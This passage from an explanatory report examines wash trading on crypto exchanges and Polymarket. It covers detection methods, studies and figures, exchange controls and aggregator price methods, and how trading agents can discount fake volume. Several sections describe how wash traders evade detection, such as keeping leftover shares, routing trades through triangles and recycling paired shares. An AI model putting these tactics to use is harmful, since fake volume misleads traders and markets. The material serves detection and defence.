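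A wash trader needs more money to imitate the large trades in real markets. A bot can produce $300,000 of volume from 1,000 trades of $300 by reusing $300 worth of tokens. If the trade sizes instead follow a power law with α = 1.5 and a minimum of $100, the expected volume is the same, but the largest of the 1,000 trades will typically be over $10,000. The fees are no higher, but the wash trader needs enough inventory for the largest trade and loses more if an outsider intercepts one of the large trades. An exchange that reports trades that never happened needs no inventory.

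Timing is a little harder to fake. The bot can match the rest of the market by tracking a large exchange and trading more when volume rises there. It will always lag slightly, but a few seconds hardly matter in data that an analyst totals by the minute. The ratio of volume to depth is the most expensive test to pass. To triple the volume and keep the ratio normal, the bot must also triple the depth, with orders close enough to the current price that other people may fill them.

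## Detecting wash trades from wallets and counterparties

On an exchange that settles trades on a public blockchain, anyone can see whether a group of wallets trades mainly with one another. This can expose a wash-trading bot even if it copies the sizes of ordinary trades. In *Detecting and Quantifying Wash Trading on Decentralized Cryptocurrency Exchanges*, Victor and Weintraud (2021) examined two early exchanges of this kind, IDEX and EtherDelta. Trade sizes on both looked natural, with peaks at round amounts, so tests based on size would have found little wrong, but Victor and Weintraud found $159 million of wash trades using the wallet records.

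### Trades that go in loops

Victor and Weintraud looked for sets of trades that left every wallet with about as many tokens as it started with. Even 50 trades form over a quadrillion possible sets, too many to check, so they began by finding wallets that repeatedly traded in loops.

For each token, the researchers drew an arrow from seller to buyer for every trade. They put wallets in the same group if a path of arrows led from each of them to every other. Because a loop can form by chance, they then removed one trade in each direction between each pair of wallets and searched again, repeating this until no trades were left. They kept only the groups that turned up at least 100 times.

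Next, they took a group's trades in one token over an hour and calculated each wallet's purchases minus its sales. If every difference was between -1% and 1% of the average trade size, they labeled all the trades as wash trades. Otherwise they dropped the last trade and recalculated until the differences fell within that range or only one trade remained. They then repeated the process over a day and a week, using the trades they had not yet labeled.

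| | IDEX | EtherDelta |
|---|---|---|
| Trades examined, 2017 to May 2020 | 5.3 million | 3.6 million |
| Wash trades found | 213,029 | 69,711 |
| Share of all trades | 4.0% | 1.3% |
| Wash volume | $83.5 million | $75.8 million |
| Part of that volume in which an account traded with itself | $12.6 million | $64.8 million |
| Tokens with any wash trades | 32% | 42% |

Wash trades made up low shares of all trades, but about 10% of EtherDelta's tokens had almost no other volume, so the overall shares are misleading for anyone choosing a token. Wash trading was also most frequent at the beginning and end of a token's trading life, so an agent that looks for newly active tokens would encounter more of it than average.

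Victor and Weintraud describe their totals as a lower bound because they used strict settings. Accepting groups that appeared only ten times would have caught more wash traders, but it would also have flagged more short-term traders who happened to buy tokens back from the same person.

### How one interception breaks a loop

Suppose A sells 100 tokens to B, B sells them to C, and C offers them to A. If A buys them, all three wallets end with the holdings they started with. If an outsider buys them first, no trade leads back to A, so the method finds no loop and misses the two earlier trades between colluding wallets.

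An interception can also hide later trades. Suppose A and B plan to trade 100 tokens back and forth for an hour. After A's first sale, an outsider buys the tokens from B. A buys another 100 from someone else, and the two wallets carry on. The method considers only the trades between A and B:

| Trade | A's purchases minus sales |
|---|---|
| A → B | −100 |
| A → B, after the interception | −200 |
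| B → A | −100 |
| A → B | −200 |
| B → A | −100 |

A's total never returns to zero, so the method flags nothing in that hour, no matter how many trades follow. Dropping trades from the end doesn't help, because the unmatched trade comes first.

### Scoring wallets by their counterparties

Sirolly, Ma and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require trades to balance in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (2026). It uses the fact that wash traders usually close their positions, selling what they bought so they can reuse the money. Market makers do this too, but they trade with all sorts of traders, while wash traders deal mostly with other wallets that also close their positions.

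The researchers, from Columbia University and Barnard College, applied the method to Polymarket, which runs a separate market for each question, such as whether a team will win a championship. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the answer is yes, and a "No" share pays $1 if it is no. Polymarket did not check users' identities or charge trading fees during the study. Many users also expected it to give away a token to active traders, which gave them a reason to inflate their volume. Polymarket confirmed the giveaway in October 2025.

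Each wallet gets a starting score, x₀, which is the share of its volume in markets where it closed a position at least once. A position counts as closed when it falls to 0.5% or less of its largest size since the previous closing. A wallet with 80% of its volume in such markets starts at 0.8. The method then repeatedly updates all the scores until they settle at

x = (x₀ + Bx) / 2

where x is the list of final scores and B is a table of the share of each wallet's volume that it traded with each counterparty. A wallet's final score is therefore the average of its own starting score and its counterparties' final scores, weighted by volume.

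Two wallets that close their positions and trade only with each other both start with a score of 1. Their final score x satisfies x = (1 + x)/2, so it is also 1.

A market maker might always close its positions and serve only customers who trade with nobody else and hold their shares until the market is settled. The market maker then starts at 1 and its customers start at 0.

| Update | Market maker | Each customer |
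|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 |
| First | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Final | 0.667 | 0.333 |

The market maker's final score m and each customer's final score h satisfy m = (1 + h)/2 and h = m/2, so m = 2/3 and h = 1/3. The method flags a trade only if both wallets score above a threshold of at least 0.8, so it flags none of the market maker's trades.

An interception weakens this method much less than it weakens the search for loops. If two wash traders do a fraction s of their volume with each other and the rest with outsiders who score 0, each has a final score of 1/(2 − s). With 99% of their volume between themselves, they each score 0.99. Their scores fall below 0.8 only when outsiders account for more than a quarter of their volume.

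The same formula could flag honest traders. Two firms that close their positions and do 90% of their volume with each other would score at least 0.91, whether or not they were colluding. Kalshi described a similar pattern to explain the trading in its ether contracts, with fast traders repeatedly filling one market maker's orders. If both sides regularly closed their positions, a high score would not show whether Kalshi or its accusers were right.

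### A threshold for each market

Honest bots can also score highly, and their number varies by market. Sirolly and colleagues therefore choose a separate threshold for each market, between 0.8 and 0.99. At each possible threshold, they identify the wallets that would have at least one flagged trade and calculate

spillover = 1 − (volume among those wallets) / (all volume involving those wallets)

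If the high-scoring wallets trade 98,000 shares among themselves and 2,000 with others, spillover is 2%, as expected from a group of wash traders with a few intercepted trades. If they trade 60,000 among themselves and 40,000 with others, spillover is 40%, and they are probably not a closed group.

The method picks the threshold with the lowest spillover. It treats all spillover values below 0.1% as equal and breaks ties by picking the lowest threshold, which flags the most trades. If spillover exceeds 10% at every threshold, it flags nothing in that market.

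This last rule protects honest traders, but it can also hide wash trading in a busy market. If many honest bots score highly and trade with everyone, they can push spillover above 10% even when a closed group is also active. The method flagged nothing in Polymarket's three largest markets, which asked whether Donald Trump would win the 2024 election, whether Kamala Harris would win it, and whether Trump would be inaugurated.

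Fortune (2024) reported that Chaos Labs, a cryptocurrency research firm, put wash trading at about a third of volume in the presidential market. The firm excluded users who seemed to be market makers, then compared other heavy traders' purchases with their sales and their holdings with their volume. An honest day trader also buys and sells similar amounts and holds little, so this approach may count some honest trading as wash trading. The Columbia method's estimate of zero may be too low, since it only means that no threshold isolated a closed group.

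### How much Polymarket volume the method flagged

The study covers 29.0 billion shares, worth $15.5 billion, traded from November 2022 to 12 October 2025. The method flagged 24.2% of the shares. A single threshold for all markets would have flagged 29.2% at 0.9 and 18.0% at 0.99.

Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Volume Inflated by ‘Artificial’ Activity, Study Finds* (2025) reported the result as 25% of all buying and selling, but the 25% is a fraction of the shares traded, not of the money spent. A share costing a tenth of a cent counts as much as one costing 99 cents, so a wash trader can produce more volume from the same capital by trading cheap shares. In a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, people traded 326.5 million shares for only $2.6 million, and the method flagged 98.5% of the volume. This is easy to miss because Polymarket put a dollar sign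 in front of its share counts.

Of the 1.26 million wallets that had ever traded, 14% (about 176,000) had more than half of their volume flagged. These wallets probably belong to far fewer people, since the two largest clusters the researchers identified together contained about 152,000 wallets.

Flagged volume began to rise in July 2024 and peaked at nearly 60% of weekly volume in December. It had fallen below 5% by May 2025, then returned to about 20% in early October. It also differed greatly by subject:

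| Category | Share of all volume flagged | Highest weekly share |
|---|---|---|
| Sports | 45% | 90%, October 2024 |
| Elections | 17% | 95%, March 2025 |
| Politics | 12% | 60%, December 2024 |
| Crypto | 3% | 21%, October 2025 |

Even these averages are a poor guide to any particular market. Fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, and most of the 50 largest had either at least 90% of their volume flagged or at most 10%. An agent that reduced every market's volume by a quarter would therefore get the volume wrong in nearly every market. In a market on whether the Sacramento Kings would win the 2025 basketball championship, the method flagged 93% of 378 million shares. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by volume over the previous 24 hours, so markets with inflated volume tend to appear near the top.

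### The MAY wallets

Two hundred wallets with names beginning with "MAY" traded 116.5 million shares, almost entirely with one another. For example, on 16 November 2024, in a market on whether the Republican candidate would win Pennsylvania by 1.0% to 1.5%, MAY20 bought 7,291 Yes shares at 1.7 cents while MAY175 bought the same number of No shares at 98.3 cents. MAY175 and a third wallet, MAY176, then traded the No shares back and forth about 90 times in half an hour, adding roughly 650,000 shares of volume. The wallets needed only about $14,500 to do this.

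The trading stopped when MAY176 tried to buy the No shares back from MAY175 and an outsider's order for Yes shares matched MAY176's order first. Polymarket can fill a buy order for Yes and a buy order for No by creating a new pair of shares, so MAY175 and MAY176 each ended up with 7,291 No shares. MAY175 closed its position with MAY20, and MAY176 later sold its shares to outsiders.

At the start, almost a third of the 453 wallets in this market had scores of at least 0.9. After three updates, fewer than 14% did, and only five of those had traded with another high scorer. The chosen threshold was 0.915, with a spillover of 2.2%. Three of the five flagged wallets, the MAY wallets, accounted for 57% of the market's share volume.

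The MAY wallets belonged to a larger network of 1,028 wallets. The researchers traced the network's money to a single wallet that had sent about $5,000 to each of six others. Such transfers, made outside Polymarket, are strong evidence of common ownership. The scoring method does not use them, yet it flagged 99.9% of the trading within the network. If the six transfers, about $30,000 in total, were all the capital, the owner used each dollar over 13,000 times on average to produce $407 million of volume.

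The network lost only $511 in total. The MAY wallets lost $58 on $113 million of trades, or about 51 cents per million dollars. The exchange charged no fee, so interception was almost the only cost left in the formula for fake volume.

### Clusters that each method missed

Sirolly and colleagues also ran Victor and Weintraud's test for balanced trades on Polymarket. They dropped the requirement that a group appear many times, because many of the suspected wash traders went through a loop only once. The test flagged 26.5% of the volume that their own scoring method flagged, and the scoring method flagged 80.5% of the volume that the test flagged. By these figures, the test flagged about 8% of all volume, a third as much as the scoring method.

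The methods compare differently on individual clusters. The researchers identified the clusters from transfers, similar names and trading records, and by following the trades of suspicious wallets. The last two columns give the percentage of each cluster's internal trading that each method flagged.

| Cluster | Wallets | Shares traded | Scoring method | Balanced trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAY | 200 | 116.5 million | 100% | 89.4% |
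| Lander | 109,142 | 932.7 million | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Fantasy | 514 | 109.2 million | 94.4% | 5.7% |
| TwoTrade | 890 | 81.9 million | 8.7% | 72.2% |
| monasa | 1,816 | 21.1 million | 0.0% | 30.0% |

Whoever controlled the Fantasy wallets tried to make them look ordinary by making some trades with outsiders and keeping a few shares after each wash trade. Occasionally two of the wallets bought opposite sides of a bet and held them until the result, so one made a large profit and the other an equal loss. The scoring method still flagged nearly all of the trading among the wallets, because it counts small leftover positions as closed and small trades hardly affect a wallet's starting score.

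TwoTrade used triangles in which a central wallet dealt with many others, each of which traded only twice. When an outsider intercepted one of the trades, a wallet was sometimes left holding shares until the market settled, which gave it a starting score of 0. This happened often enough to pull many of the cluster's scores down to between 0.8 and 0.9, apparently below the thresholds in most of its markets.

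The main wallet in the monasa cluster bought about 15,000 shares in a market on Germany's next government. It sold roughly 12,000 of them to three wallets and bought them back within seconds. It did this 280 times in about four hours, with three new wallets each time, and kept at least 3,000 shares throughout. Its 1,811 trading partners across this market and one other had all opened their accounts within 18 minutes of each other.

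Sirolly and colleagues point to the 3,000 shares as a way to avoid detection, because a wallet that never sells all its shares never closes its position. If the central wallet starts at 0 and its partners, who trade only with it, start at 1, the central wallet ends at 1/3 and the partners at 2/3. The honest market maker and its customers have the same scores with the roles reversed, so the method flags nothing. In the German market, however, monasa sold its last shares to outsiders over the following nine days. That should count as closing its position, so the 3,000 shares may not fully explain why the method missed it there.

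Some artificial trading doesn't involve collusion. In a market on ice hockey's Stanley Cup, 3,866 wallets bought shares from 12 apparent market makers at 99.6 cents and sold them back at 99.5 cents. The wallets seem to have had a common owner, but the market makers may have been honest. If they were, the trades fall outside the definition of wash trades, but they were just as misleading to anyone who took volume as a sign of interest. The trades made up 4.6% of the market's volume, and the method generally does not flag this pattern.

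### Why later estimates are lower

Several studies from 2026 give much smaller figures for Polymarket, partly because they measure something else. *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (Dubach, 2026) examined 600 markets over four weeks in February and March 2026. The median wash share was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. *Polymarket-v1 Database* (Qin and Yang, 2026) used a measure based on loops and found a median of zero in every category.

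The median market's wash-traded share can be close to zero even when wash trading makes up much of the total volume. If nine markets each have 100 shares of real volume and a tenth market has 1,000 shares, 900 of them wash traded, the median share is zero but the overall share is 47%. Similarly, in the Columbia results, fewer than 10% of markets had any flagged trades, so the median market had none, although the method flagged nearly a quarter of all volume.

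Dubach also used a much narrower rule. It flags a trade if the same wallet is on both sides, or if two wallets trade twice within 128 blocks (a little over four minutes) and swap who posts the order and who fills it. Polymarket has blocked trades between a wallet and itself since April 2023, so the rule depends almost entirely on the second test. That test ignores which wallet buys and which sells, so two wallets can trade back and forth without being flagged if the same one always posts the orders. Wash trades that run through triangles or chains of wallets can also escape. Dubach calls the result an explicit lower bound, but two honest bots could also fill each other's orders within four minutes, so some of the flagged trades may be real.

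Wash trading may also have become less common by then. Qin and Yang report that Polymarket introduced trading fees in stages from January to March 2026. Even a 0.1% fee would have cost the MAY wallets about $113,000 instead of $58. Nobody has run the Columbia method on all of Polymarket's markets for this later period, so the effect of the fees on wash trading is unknown.

In *Whether Is Not When*, Fan, Sun and Zhao (2026) applied the Columbia method to markets about geopolitical conflicts and flagged 13.8% of the shares traded. This is close to the 12% that Sirolly and colleagues found for politics, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Fan and colleagues calculated each wallet's score only from the markets they studied. Suppose a wallet does 10% of its volume in these markets, where it closes its positions, and 90% in sports, where it never does. Its starting score would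 be 1 in their calculation but 0.1 in the original. Sirolly and colleagues used all markets to reduce false alarms, since two strangers may happen to trade mainly with each other in one small market but are unlikely to do so everywhere.

Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, wanted to remove possible wash trades before studying returns, not to estimate their number. They used a concentration index,

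H = p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …

where each p is the share of a wallet's volume with one counterparty. H is 1 for a wallet with one counterparty, 0.5 for one that splits its volume evenly between two, and 0.1 for one that splits it evenly among ten. They excluded all purchases by wallets with an index of at least 0.5, which removed 17.7% of wallets but only 3.9% of the money spent.

Much of the difference between those two percentages probably comes from customers who made few purchases. Someone who has made only one purchase has an index of 1, but that isn't evidence of wash trading. An earlier study by Akey and colleagues avoided this problem by applying the index only to wallets with at least 100 trades. The filter also misses large clusters, because a wallet that spreads its trades evenly over 1,000 accomplices has an index of 0.001. Because the filter applies only to buyers, that wallet's purchases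 would stay in the data even if each accomplice traded with nobody else.

### Error rates without known wash trades

None of these studies had ground truth for Polymarket. Without it, researchers cannot calculate a method's precision, which is the fraction of flagged volume that is really wash trading, or its recall, which is the fraction of wash trading that it flags. Both matter for the estimate, because

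true wash share = flagged share × precision / recall

If the Columbia method had a precision of 95% and a recall of 60%, the true wash share would be 38% instead of 24.2%. With a precision of 60% and a recall of 95%, it would be 15%. These error rates are hypothetical, but nothing published rules them out.

Sirolly and colleagues offer indirect evidence that false alarms are limited. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, their method flagged almost nothing before June 2024, although Polymarket already had genuine traders by then. The flagged volume then rose along with the number of new wallets, but the total value of shares held did not rise to match. High-scoring wallets also closed positions quickly, as wash traders would be expected to. Among wallets that had closed a position, 44% of high-scoring ones typically did so within a minute, compared with 6% of low-scoring ones, and the method had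 not used timing to score them. But honest trading bots also close positions quickly, and they may have become more common over the same period.

The evidence on recall comes mainly from the identified clusters and probably overstates it. These clusters account for less than a tenth of all volume, and the researchers found them because their names, transfers or trading patterns stood out. The researchers also chose some of the method's settings by checking whether it flagged the obvious clusters in a set of example markets. A careful wash trader who funded each wallet separately through an exchange would be less likely to appear among the test cases.

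The leaked Mt. Gox records contain some certain cases of wash trading, but only the simplest kind, in which an account trades with itself. According to Sirolly and colleagues, these trades made up 1.4% of the exchange's bitcoin volume in the published version of Aloosh and Li's study, far below the one-third that Amiram and colleagues attribute to the same researchers. Detecting these trades does not show that a method can also detect a cluster of a thousand wallets.

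Wash traders can also change their behavior once they know the detection rules. On Polymarket, one wallet could buy Yes shares while another bought the matching No shares. The second wallet could then transfer its shares to the first, which could exchange each pair for $1 and start again. Sirolly and colleagues describe this method, which recovers the capital without selling any shares. Their detection scores depend only on purchases and sales, so both wallets would look like customers who bought shares and kept them.

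## What exchanges and data providers can verify or correct

An exchange can see whose accounts are on each side of a trade, which outsiders can only guess at, and it can set rules that make wash trading harder. The data providers between the exchange and the agent can exclude suspicious volume, or calculate prices in ways that reduce the effect of fake volume.

### Four questions about a volume figure

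Suppose an agent reads that 150,000 units of a token traded yesterday, but doesn't know that 100,000 of them were wash trades. It might check whether the figure came from its stated source, whether anyone altered it in transit, whether the trades took place, and whether the buyer and seller in each trade were independent.

| Evidence | Right source? | Unaltered? | Trades took place? | Independent sides? |
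|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Public blockchain | Yes, by address | Yes | Yes | No, but it gives clues |
| Identity checks | No | No | No | Reveal some common owners, but not collusion |
| Exchange surveillance | No | No | Yes, to the exchange | Often, to the exchange |

A sender signs a message by running it through a calculation that also uses a secret key. If someone changes 50,000 to 150,000 on the way, the signature no longer matches. CoinGecko, an aggregator of cryptocurrency data, signs the notifications it pushes to customers' servers, according to its data service's change log, *Filters for Derivatives Tickers* (2026). Some blockchain price feeds run more checks. RedStone's *Data Flow* describes one that accepts prices only from registered operators with valid signatures, rejects old data, and requires a minimum number of submissions before it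 calculates a price.

These checks would stop an outsider from inserting a false figure, but the 150,000 units would pass because the exchange did report them. A signature also doesn't show whether any trades are missing. *Talos Exchange Scorecard Methodology* (Ramirez and Suddreth, 2026) gives exchanges credit for numbering their trades in sequence, so that customers can notice gaps.

Signed data can also mislead without any attacker. Dubach tried to infer from Polymarket's public feed whether the buyer or the seller had initiated each trade. In the 100 largest markets, the inferences matched the blockchain for about 59% of volume, compared with about half for guessing.

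On a blockchain, the source of a wallet's money can give clues about its owner. Kaiko traced two wallets that had traded NexFundAI, but had never transacted with each other, to the same funding wallet. That wallet had received its money through Railgun, a privacy service, so the trail linked the two wallets without revealing an owner.

### Controls at the exchange and their loopholes

An exchange can stop an account from filling its own orders, as Kalshi does. The wash trader's simplest response is to open a second account. The block also does nothing in an automated pool, where traders trade with the pool rather than with each other.

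Identity checks make it harder for a wash trader to open a second account, because the exchange can compare the owners' names. The trader can still borrow someone else's account or trade with a partner who has passed the checks honestly. The checks also no longer distinguish good exchanges from bad ones very well. Talos, which sells trading software and market data, stopped treating them as a major sign of quality in 2025 because most exchanges had them, although it still deducts points from those without them.

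An exchange's surveillance staff can look for traders who repeatedly trade with each other. They can see order times and account owners, but may not see payments between those traders outside the exchange. The exchange also earns money from trading volume, and sometimes it does the wash trading itself, as Coinsquare did.

Fees make every wash trade more expensive. Polymarket introduced them first for crypto markets, then for sports, and then for politics and other subjects, so Qin and Yang could estimate their effect by comparing markets that already had fees with markets that did not yet. They found that fees lowered the wash share by only 0.036 percentage points, but their loop-based measure was already near zero in most markets and has no known error rate, so the real effect could be much larger. Fees also made trading more expensive for honest traders. One measure of the bid-ask spread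 rose by about 0.8 cents on shares that pay at most a dollar. Qin and Yang warn that their statistics make these estimates look more precise than they are.

The loophole in fees is the refund, such as the one that lets some firms trade Kalshi's perpetual futures for free.

An exchange can also reward standing orders instead of volume. But a firm required to keep its orders in place for 95% of every hour, as in Kalshi's example, can still withdraw them for three minutes. It will probably choose the minutes when prices are moving fastest and an agent most needs someone to trade with. The payment could also cover the losses of a firm that lets a partner trade against its orders at bad prices. An agent can trade against such orders, but they aren't evidence of interest in the contract, because Kalshi pays the firm to post them.

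### Choosing which exchanges to count

Talos publishes a figure called trusted volume, which counts only trading on exchanges that earn at least a B for data quality. The grade depends partly on first digits and trade sizes, and partly on tests of how trades follow one another.

One of these tests uses sequences of four consecutive trades. Either a buyer or a seller starts each trade, so there are 16 possible patterns. If buyers start 60% of trades and each trade is independent, four purchases in a row should make up 0.6⁴, or 13%, of sequences. Real markets have more long runs than this because news sends many traders in the same direction. A bot that picks sides at random produces roughly the expected 13%, and an exchange loses points if its patterns are too close to random.

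Another test checks for round trips, in which a purchase and a sale of nearly the same size and price occur close together in time. An exchange's score on this test falls quickly once round trips exceed about 10% of volume.

Trusted volume counts either all of an exchange's reported volume or none of it. If an exchange reports $100 million of volume, 20% of it fake, and passes, the full $100 million counts. If another reports $100 million, 60% of it fake, and fails, its $40 million of real trades is left out. Ramirez and Suddreth say that a passing grade does not mean all the volume is real.

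The grade is also less useful for small tokens. Talos runs its tests on a sample from each exchange's most liquid markets, so an exchange can earn an A for its bitcoin trading while someone wash trades an obscure token there. An agent that buys small tokens would need a grade for each market.

CoinGecko has graded exchanges since 2019. It originally used visits to an exchange's website as evidence of real customers, but people now trade mostly through apps and software. According to CoinGecko's *Trust Score Basilisk Update*, a growing number of exchanges were also "systematically gaming the algorithm". The updated score compares each exchange's volume and order book for the largest coins with those of exchanges that CoinGecko trusts. It also gives credit for regulation, after CoinGecko checks each license against official registers.

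CoinGecko now grades exchanges relative to one another. Talos has replaced the comparison among exchanges in its first-digit test with fixed thresholds, because an exchange could pass the old test if all the others were just as bad. Fixed thresholds are safer for an agent, because an exchange can rank near the top and still report a lot of fake volume if most of the industry is wash trading.

### Prices that fake volume can and cannot move

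Many providers combine prices from several exchanges into a volume-weighted average, which gives busier exchanges more influence. Suppose a token trades on five exchanges. On the smallest, E, a wash trader fabricates 50,000 units of volume at $11.00. E has so few orders that he can do this without filling anyone else's.

| Exchange | Price | Real volume | Reported volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $9.99 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
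| B | $10.00 | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| C | $10.00 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| D | $10.01 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| E | $11.00 | 1,000 | 51,000 |

The average price is $10.02 when weighted by real volume, so E's odd price hardly matters. The average rises to $10.51 when weighted by reported volume. The median, the middle of the five prices, is $10.00 in both cases.

An outlier rule can also protect the average. CoinGecko removes prices that are unusually far from the median before it calculates an average. It measures this against the median absolute deviation, which is the median of the prices' distances from the median price. In the example this is one cent. E's price is 100 times that far from the median, so it is removed and the average returns to $10.00. A careful attacker would stay just inside the limit. If the rule allowed three times the median distance, he could trade at $10.03, but this would raise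 the average by less than two cents.

The median gives every exchange the same influence, however little it trades. To control it, an attacker needs false prices on three of the five exchanges, and C, D and E together have only 30% of the real volume. In 2022, RedStone gave a hypothetical example in which one large exchange quotes $2,000 and several small ones quote less than $1,900. The median is then below $1,900, though most trading takes place at $2,000. RedStone recommended volume weighting as one of the best alternatives, but that makes fake volume useful to an attacker again.

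Price feeds on blockchains combine the two methods. Chainlink runs a widely used network of oracles, which are services that put outside data on a blockchain. In its feeds, data aggregators first calculate volume-weighted averages, and Chainlink says they commonly filter out wash trading. Each node operator then takes the median of several aggregators' prices, and the network combines the operators' answers. If one aggregator makes a mistake, the median removes it. But if every aggregator counts E's fake volume and has no outlier rule, the aggregators and the feed will all report $10.51.

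Chainlink names CoinGecko as one such aggregator. CoinGecko describes only two filters for exchange volume, which drop blacklisted trading pairs and pairs inactive for over three hours. A blacklist may catch the worst cases, but wash-traded pairs are seldom inactive. CoinGecko also uses volume to choose up to 600 pairs when calculating each coin's price, so fake volume can get a pair into the calculation and then increase its weight.

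Chainlink's *Selecting Quality Data Feeds* says developers are responsible for judging the data they use. It sorts feeds by risk and warns about assets whose volume is concentrated on one exchange. This warning would be useful in the example, because E's share of reported volume jumps from 2% to 51%.

Averaging prices over time reduces the effect of a brief distortion. CoinDesk, which publishes benchmark prices as well as news, calculates a price every five seconds and averages an hour of these, weighted by volume, into a settlement rate. If all 720 prices had equal weight, one false price of $11.00 would raise a $10.00 average by about 0.14 cents. Because CoinDesk weights by volume, the false price would raise the average by 50 cents if half the hour's volume were fake and fell within those five seconds, unless another rule removed it. CF Benchmarks' *CF Mid-Price Spot Rates Methodology*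 (2026) uses the best orders in the order book instead of trades, so wash trades have no direct effect, but spoofed orders at the best price might.

None of these methods corrects the volume figure. In the example, a median keeps the price at $10.00 while reported volume doubles from 50,000 to 100,000 units. An agent can therefore get an accurate price and a false volume from the same provider.

### Counting the same trade twice

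Volume can be wrong even if nobody has faked anything. Polymarket's software records each trade twice, once for the maker, whose order was waiting, and once for the taker, who filled it. Both records are correct, but Slivkoff (2025), in *Polymarket Volume Is Being Double-Counted*, found that most public analyses added them together, so a sale of $4.13 was counted as $8.26 of volume.

In Qin and Yang's Polymarket-v1 database, the trade records from January to 28 April 2026 add up to $31.1 billion. Excluding records that name one of Polymarket's own two exchange contracts as the taker leaves $15.0 billion. Qin and Yang describe the excluded records as trades routed through the platform, but according to Slivkoff, they are second copies of trades already in the data.

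Some trades have no single correct dollar value. In one of Slivkoff's examples, a taker sold 10,000 Yes shares for $90.00. About a third went to a buyer for $28.41. Polymarket paired the rest with No shares that another trader was selling, and exchanged each pair for a dollar. The taker received $61.59 for this part and the seller of the No shares received $6,781.39. The volume is therefore $90 from the taker's side, about $6,810 from the makers' side, or 10,000 in shares. Over a month, the two dollar measures are about the same, but an agent that reads a few minutes of data from one small market could see very different figures.

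Slivkoff works at Paradigm and discloses that the investment firm owns part of Kalshi, Polymarket's competitor. Several data companies still agreed to correct their charts. According to Anue, Polymarket replied that its own website had always counted only the taker's side.

Double counting also distorts estimates of wash trading. If $3 billion of the $15.0 billion were wash trades, the wash share would be 20%. An analyst who divided the same $3 billion by $31.1 billion would get about 10%.

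A correction can mislead an agent. On 10 November 2026, CoinGecko began counting each contract only once in open interest, the value of futures contracts that traders still hold. Figures for exchanges that had reported both sides fell by about half overnight. The data arrived in the same format as before, so an agent with a rule to sell when open interest halves could have sold because of a change in accounting. CoinGecko had announced the change 11 days earlier in a notice for developers.

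### What a feed for agents should carry

A person can look up how a provider counts trades, but an agent usually acts on the fields it receives. A feed for agents should therefore include the counting rule, the estimated wash share and the uncertainty of that estimate alongside each volume figure. For the token in the first example, the feed might report 150,000 units, with each trade counted once, and a wash share of 50% to 75%. The agent could then calculate that real volume was probably between 37,500 and 75,000 units, a range that includes the true figure of 50,000.

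In June 2025 CoinGecko removed adjusted exchange volume from its feed because of changes at an outside data source. In March 2026 it stopped providing a green, yellow or red rating for each trading pair. Since November it has listed pairs by volume unless the customer chooses another order. An older agent that still requests the most trusted pairs first now receives the highest-volume pairs first, without an error message. This order favors wash traders, who inflate volume.

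CoinGecko labels trades as anomalous if they have rounding errors, zero values, or irregular prices or dollar amounts, so these criteria don't catch a wash trade at an ordinary price.

Jupiter, a trading service on Solana, provides an API that gives tokens an organic score from 0 to 100, based on their holders, liquidity and market behavior, and on trading by users Jupiter considers real. A score of 23 does not mean that 23% of the volume is real, so an agent cannot use the score to correct a volume figure. Jupiter's *What is Organic Score?* also warns that sophisticated traders may manipulate the statistics.

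Dune, a blockchain data company, publishes a table of payments by agents and states that each row is one completed payment on the blockchain. It classifies these payments as commerce with "high" confidence. This rating is easy to misread because it applies to the type of payment, not to whether the buyer and seller are different people. A one-cent payment from a seller to itself through x402 would get the same rating.

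Neither Talos nor any of these providers appears to attach all three items to a volume figure: a counting rule, a wash share and an error range. The wash share is probably the hardest to supply, because the error rates of most detection methods are unknown. A provider could still report the results of two or three different methods, and the agent could treat a wide gap between them as a reason for caution. Signing the estimate would let the agent verify who made it, but not whether it was accurate.

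### Published filters and secret ones

Publishing a filter lets outsiders find its mistakes. In Talos's document, for example, an exchange passes the volume correlation test with a score above −1 and fails with a score of 1 or below, so a score of 0 would both pass and fail. The second threshold is probably missing a minus sign, but a reader can spot the contradiction and ask Talos about it.

Publishing a detection test also helps wash traders evade it. Ramirez and Suddreth write that Benford's law "can be trivially gamed" and cite the exchange MEXC as an example. In early 2025, the first digits of its trade sizes matched the law much more closely than those of honest markets with a similar number of trades, and it passed the test. Talos now fails exchanges whose match is too close. A wash trader can respond by adding a little random error or by copying an honest exchange's trade sizes.

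Artemis keeps its x402 filter secret for this reason, and Jupiter explains only in general terms how its *Organic Score* works. Secrecy hurts honest projects. In March 2026, a Jupiter developer said that token projects often asked why their score was only 23 when they had real volume, and admitted to having no ready answer. An outsider has little chance of proving a score wrong if even the staff cannot explain it.

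Keeping the formula secret may not delay an attacker for long either. Jupiter updates its data in real time, and anyone can request a token's score. An issuer can try 30 wallets one day and 300 the next, see which raises the score more, and continue from there without learning the formula. A provider can make this harder by updating scores less often or rounding them, but honest users then get less information too.

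A better compromise is to publish the tests but keep the choice of data unpredictable. Talos already samples randomly chosen periods. If it doesn't reveal the periods in advance, a wash trader who wants to pass has to imitate ordinary trading all day. Providers could also show their exact rules to an independent auditor and publish the error rates the auditor finds.

Publishing a test's rules weakens it least when the test is expensive to pass. Comparing volume with depth is one such test, because knowing the rule doesn't make the extra orders any cheaper to place. Talos applies this test to orders within 0.1% of the current price but counts the result towards a separate liquidity grade, so an exchange can fail it and still contribute to trusted volume.

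## How an agent can discount signals that are cheap to fake

An agent can rarely prove that a particular trade was a wash trade, but it can give less weight to signals that a bad seller could easily produce. It can use Bayes' rule to calculate how much less.

### What high volume is worth

Suppose one new token in five is sound, meaning that a buyer will be able to resell it without a large loss. High volume appears in 60% of sound tokens and 10% of unsound ones. Of 100 tokens, 12 of the 20 sound ones and 8 of the 80 unsound ones then have high volume. Because 12 of these 20 high-volume tokens are sound, an agent that sees high volume can raise its estimate that the token is sound from 20% to 60%.

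Now suppose that the creators of half the unsound tokens buy fake volume. Those 40 tokens then have high volume, and 4 of the other 40 unsound tokens have it without buying any. Only 12 of the 56 high-volume tokens are sound, or about 21%, so high volume is now almost no evidence that a token is sound.

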